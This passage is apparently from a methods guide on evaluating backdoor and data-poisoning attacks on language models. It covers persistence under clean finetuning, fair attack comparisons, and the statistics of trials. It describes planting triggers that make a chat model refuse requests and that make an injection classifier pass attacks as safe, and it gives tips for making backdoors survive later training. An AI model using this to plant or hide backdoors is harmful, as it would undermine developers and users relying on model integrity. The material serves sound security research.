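For language models, researchers usually test whether a backdoor persists by finetuning the poisoned model further. *Thought-Transfer* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on poisoned data for three epochs, then on an equal amount of new clean data for three more, and the attack still worked. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) followed clean finetuning with training on other tasks, for three epochs per stage. This sequence is closer to what happens when one developer publishes a model and others adapt it,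 though 40% of the examples in the initial poisoned stage carried the backdoor.

The persistence of backdoors can differ between tasks within the same system. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), training one component of a speech model on clean data erased backdoors that affected transcription and the recognition of a speaker's gender or age. A backdoor in emotion recognition weakened but remained. The paper's explanation is that a voice can plausibly express either of two emotions, so the clean examples contradict that backdoor less directly.

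A plateau in ASR doesn't show that a backdoor will last. *Poison-then-Hide* compared checkpoints with similarly strong backdoors but different clean accuracy, then finetuned each on clean data. The checkpoints with higher clean accuracy tended to keep more of the backdoor, with a correlation of 0.54. An attacker who controls this stage of training would do better to keep training well after the ASR levels off.

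The length of the clean stage needs as much care as the length of the poisoned stage. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which attacks the search component of AI agents, plots the results of clean finetuning at checkpoints from 5 to 30 epochs. Answers to triggered questions stayed much worse than answers to clean ones throughout, and longer training brought no consistent recovery. Reporting only the defence's best checkpoint would have left this out. A defender would also need to know the trigger already to use it to choose when to stop.

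## Setting up a comparison step by step

This example compares two hypothetical attacks on one finetuning task. A company finetunes an open chat model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 customer-service conversations, some of which come from outsiders. The attacker wants the model to refuse any request that contains a certain phrase. Attack A is a one-shot method that scores existing conversations with a surrogate model and poisons the most promising ones. Attack B alternates between rewriting its poisoned conversations word by word and retraining the surrogate on the result, for four regeneration rounds. All numbers for these attacks, the company and its model are illustrative.

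### The claim and the attacker's access

The evaluator replaces a vague claim such as "B is stronger than A" with one that can be tested, such as "B has a higher mean ASR than A on newly trained victims when each attack uses 50 poisoned examples, four rounds and the same amount of compute." The evaluator also decides how large a gap would matter in practice, here five percentage points, because that determines how many training runs the test needs.

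It is best to write the claim down before running anything. This plan compares the attacks at three poison counts, with and without rounds, which makes six comparisons. If the attacks were equally strong and the six tests independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would still be 26%. An evaluator who chose the main comparison after seeing the results could easily choose one that was significant by chance.

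The attacker is an outsider who can submit conversations and knows which base model the company uses. They can collect conversations similar to the company's, but they never see the company's data or its finetuned model. Every round therefore uses the attacker's surrogate and finishes before the victim starts training. To enforce this, the evaluator gives the attack code a separate set of conversations and saves each finished poison set before training any victim.

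### Budget, rounds and computing

The attacker may add 25, 50 or 100 conversations to the 10,000 clean ones, for rates of about 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. Reporting both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the clean dataset prevents confusion about the rate. For example, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives a rate of 4.2% for 25 poisoned examples in one place and for 23 in another. The clean dataset had 546 examples, so 4.2% matches 23 divided by 546, while 25 out of the combined 571 would be 4.4%.

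Sometimes one attack can't reach the budget of another. A clean-label attack can only poison examples that already belong to the target class, and in CIFAR-100 each class is 1% of the training data. Abad and colleagues therefore tested their clean-label attack at fewer poisoning rates than the others. The evaluator should then compare the attacks only at poisoning counts that both can reach.

The evaluator runs both attacks with no regeneration rounds and with four. Attack A was originally used without rounds, but the evaluator can add them by retraining the surrogate on A's current selection and then running the selection again. Each attack gets 20 GPU-hours per poison set in either case. With no rounds, the evaluator can use that time to train several surrogates on clean data, so any gain from four rounds comes from retraining on the poison rather than extra computing.

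The 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues shows why the crafting budget matters. They tested feature collision and convex polytope on architectures the attacker had not seen, with 250 of 2,500 images poisoned:

| Surrogates used to make the poison | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture | 17% | 5% |
| Several architectures | 69% | 37% |

Feature collision beats convex polytope in both rows. The paper that introduced convex polytope had tested it with several surrogates, and *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* calls that paper's comparison with feature collision incomplete. If only convex polytope were given several surrogates, it would appear to beat feature collision by 37% to 17%.

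Tuning should have its own limit, here 200 GPU-hours per attack, because more tries can help an old method as well as a new one. One influence method that Muhamed and colleagues used as a baseline gained 16 points on average when they tested 1,500 of its poison sets instead of ten.

### The victim and the held-out tests

Every victim trains for three epochs with the same learning-rate schedule, because that is the company's normal practice. The evaluator tests the final checkpoint and never uses the attack success rate to choose an earlier one.

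The evaluator tunes each attack's settings using two trigger phrases and one base model, then freezes them. Each trial in the final test uses a new trigger and target behaviour, and the evaluator generates new poisoned data for them with each attack. The evaluator also trains two other base models on the same poisoned data and reports those results separately, since an average could hide a failure on one model.

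The LoRA adapter study shows how much these choices can matter. All the results below use 25 poisoned examples and the same clean data:

| Setting | ASR | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original trigger | 100% | 1 |
| Same model, longer trigger made of common words | 79% | 3 |
| Same model, half as many LoRA parameters | 53% | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original trigger | 71% | 3 |

The test should also include phrases that resemble the trigger, because testing only the exact trigger would not show how easily the backdoor can be set off by accident. The original trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an internet standard. On two of the three Llama models, the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the backdoor 85% and 90% of the time, apparently because both phrases begin with the same token.

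### Reading the results

This table shows illustrative mean ASRs for the original base model:

| Poisoned examples | A, no rounds | A, four rounds | B, no rounds | B, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.25%) | 24% | 30% | 11% | 37% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 66% | 80% | 58% | 85% |
| 100 (1%) | 93% | 95% | 90% | 94% |

If a paper ran each attack as its inventors designed it, with 50 poisoned examples, it would report that B beats A by 85% to 66%. Most of that 19-point lead comes from the rounds. B leads by five points when both attacks get four rounds, and A leads by eight when neither gets any. With 100 poisoned examples, the two are almost level in either case. B is therefore a good choice for an attacker who can place few examples and can retrain, but A is better for one who can't retrain.

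Even the correct cell doesn't show how the runs differ. A mean of 85% could come from 20 victim models on which the trigger works 85% of the time each, or from 17 on which it always works and three on which it never does. A defender who tested one of those three would wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't work.

### How many training runs

To judge the five-point gap, start with the simplest kind of trial, in which each training run either succeeds or fails. Attacks on a single photograph work this way. With 100 trials and a success rate of 85%, the standard error is

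$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{100}}\approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. For 80% it is 4.0 points, and for the gap between the two it is 5.4 points, which is more than the gap itself.

The number of trials needed also depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent trials per attack is about

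$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 85% and 80%, this gives

$$N=\frac{7.84\times(0.1275+0.16)}{0.05^2}\approx 900$$

With 100 trials per attack, the test would detect the gap about 15% of the time. Larger gaps need far fewer trials, about 250 to separate 85% from 75% and 70 to separate 85% from 65%. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their 100 trials as a compromise, since each one requires retraining a classifier. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, all on the same pretrained models.

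The formula for the standard error also fails when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 100 trials succeed, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate could be 97%. When there are fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead use the standard error for a 50% success rate, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials.

### Why more test prompts don't replace more runs

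Each training run of A or B produces an ASR measured on many prompts. The same model answers every prompt in a run, so the answers are not independent trials of the attack. With one victim per attack and 1,000 prompts for each, treating them as independent would give a standard error of only 1.7 points for the gap, and a five-point lead would look conclusive. But if one victim happened to learn the backdoor unusually well, testing it on more prompts would not correct for that.

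Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true ASR between runs, $q$ the number of prompts per run and $m$ the number of runs. Let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over runs, where $p$ is a run's true ASR. The standard error of the mean ASR is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+v/q}{m}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 15 points and the mean is 85%. For a single run, the standard error is 15.6 points with 60 prompts and 15.0 with 1,000. Running four victims instead of one halves the standard error.

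At this $\sigma$, separating 85% from 80% takes about 140 runs per attack. All-or-nothing outcomes would take 900 because they vary more than ASRs, with a standard deviation of 36 points at a mean of 85%. Converting each ASR into a pass or fail, for example by checking whether it exceeds 90%, loses the benefit of the smaller variation.

Each run should include generating the poison as well as training the victim. Suppose the ASR has a standard deviation of 12 points between poison sets and 9 points between victims trained on the same set, for a combined standard deviation of 15 points. With 150 poison sets and one victim for each, the standard error of the mean is 1.2 points. With 30 sets and five victims for each, it is 2.3 points, even though both designs train 150 victims. Testing a single poison set on 150 victims would measure how good that set is but give almost no information about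 how reliably the attack produces good sets.

### Sharing seeds and targets

Some triggers and target behaviours are easier to teach than others, and some random initial parameters are more favourable. If A and B face different ones, the differences add noise to the measured gap between the attacks. The evaluator can remove much of this noise by running trials in pairs, with both attacks in a pair getting the same trigger, target behaviour, clean data, initial parameters, order of training examples and test prompts. The fixed seed in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues serves the same purpose.

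If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two attacks' ASRs within a pair, the standard error of the gap over $m$ pairs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{m}}$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the required number of runs per attack falls from about 140 to 56. If the evaluator runs 60 pairs and finds a gap of five points, the standard error is 1.7 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 8.4 points. B is probably stronger under these conditions, but its true lead could be well below the five points that would matter in practice.

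Pairing also helps when each trial either succeeds or fails, because only pairs in which one attack succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If two attacks have success rates of 85% and 80% and their results are independent, they will differ in 29% of pairs. If using the same targets for both attacks reduces that to 11%, the test needs about 340 pairs instead of 900.

The correlation is unknown in advance, so a pilot of perhaps 20 pairs is useful for estimating both $\rho$ and $\sigma$. Saving the order of the clean examples and inserting both attacks' poison at the same positions is safer than only giving both programs the same seed, because one program may use more random numbers than the other and then shuffle the data differently.

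### A sharp jump from a single seed

The LoRA adapter study shows how a single run at each poison count can mislead. The model was a classifier that labels prompts as safe or as injection attacks, which try to override an AI system's instructions. The backdoor made it label an attack as safe when the trigger came before the attack. With one seed, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples and 100% at 25. A sudden threshold could explain these results, but so could a gradual rise with large differences between runs.

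The researcher then trained three models at every count from 15 to 24. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ASR for some of these counts:

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

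The backdoor developed gradually over this range. The overall rise is clear, but the ten-point drop from 21 to 22 examples is probably noise. Individual results elsewhere in the study suggest that its standard deviations were calculated by dividing by the number of runs, which understates the spread when there are only three. The usual correction, dividing by one less than the number of runs, raises the standard deviation of 21.7 points to about 27 and gives the drop a standard error of about 19. A curve fitted to all 30 models would be more reliable than the mean at any one count.

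The ASR in each run was measured on 60 test prompts, which would account for a standard deviation of only about 6 points at an ASR of 70%. Most of the spread at 22 examples must therefore come from differences between the trained models. The study attributes this spread to which examples the attacker poisoned, which is plausible given how much this choice mattered in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues. But one seed controlled the choice of examples, the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the results can't separate these causes. Using a separate seed for each and changing one seed at a time would separate them.

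Even a mean over several seeds can hide large differences between runs. On a larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters), five poisoned examples gave a mean ASR of 26%, but the three runs scored 3%, 15% and 58%. On Llama 3.2 1B with 25 poisoned examples, one run reached at most 30%, while the other two scored between 72% and 97%, depending on the evaluation.

### What a paper should report

Others can reuse a comparison only if they can rebuild it. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the papers on backdoor defences they reviewed released their code, but fewer than half reported clean accuracy and few gave running times. Publishing finished poison has risks, and Muhamed and colleagues released their code but withheld ready-made poison sets and backdoored models. With the code, data and seeds, other researchers can usually recreate them. A paper that compares attacks should report:

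- the main claim, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- what the attacker knew and could query, and when the poison became final
- the poison count, the size of the clean dataset, and whether poisoned examples replaced clean ones or added to them
- the regeneration rounds, surrogate training and GPU-hours each attack used to make its poison, all on the same hardware
- the number of settings the researchers tried for each attack, and the computing this took
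- the victim's full training recipe, stopping rule and tested checkpoint
- the models and triggers used for tuning, and those kept for the final test
- the ASR and clean accuracy of every run, with separate seeds for the choice of poison, initial parameters and data order
- the same measurements for unpoisoned models, and for poisoned models without the trigger
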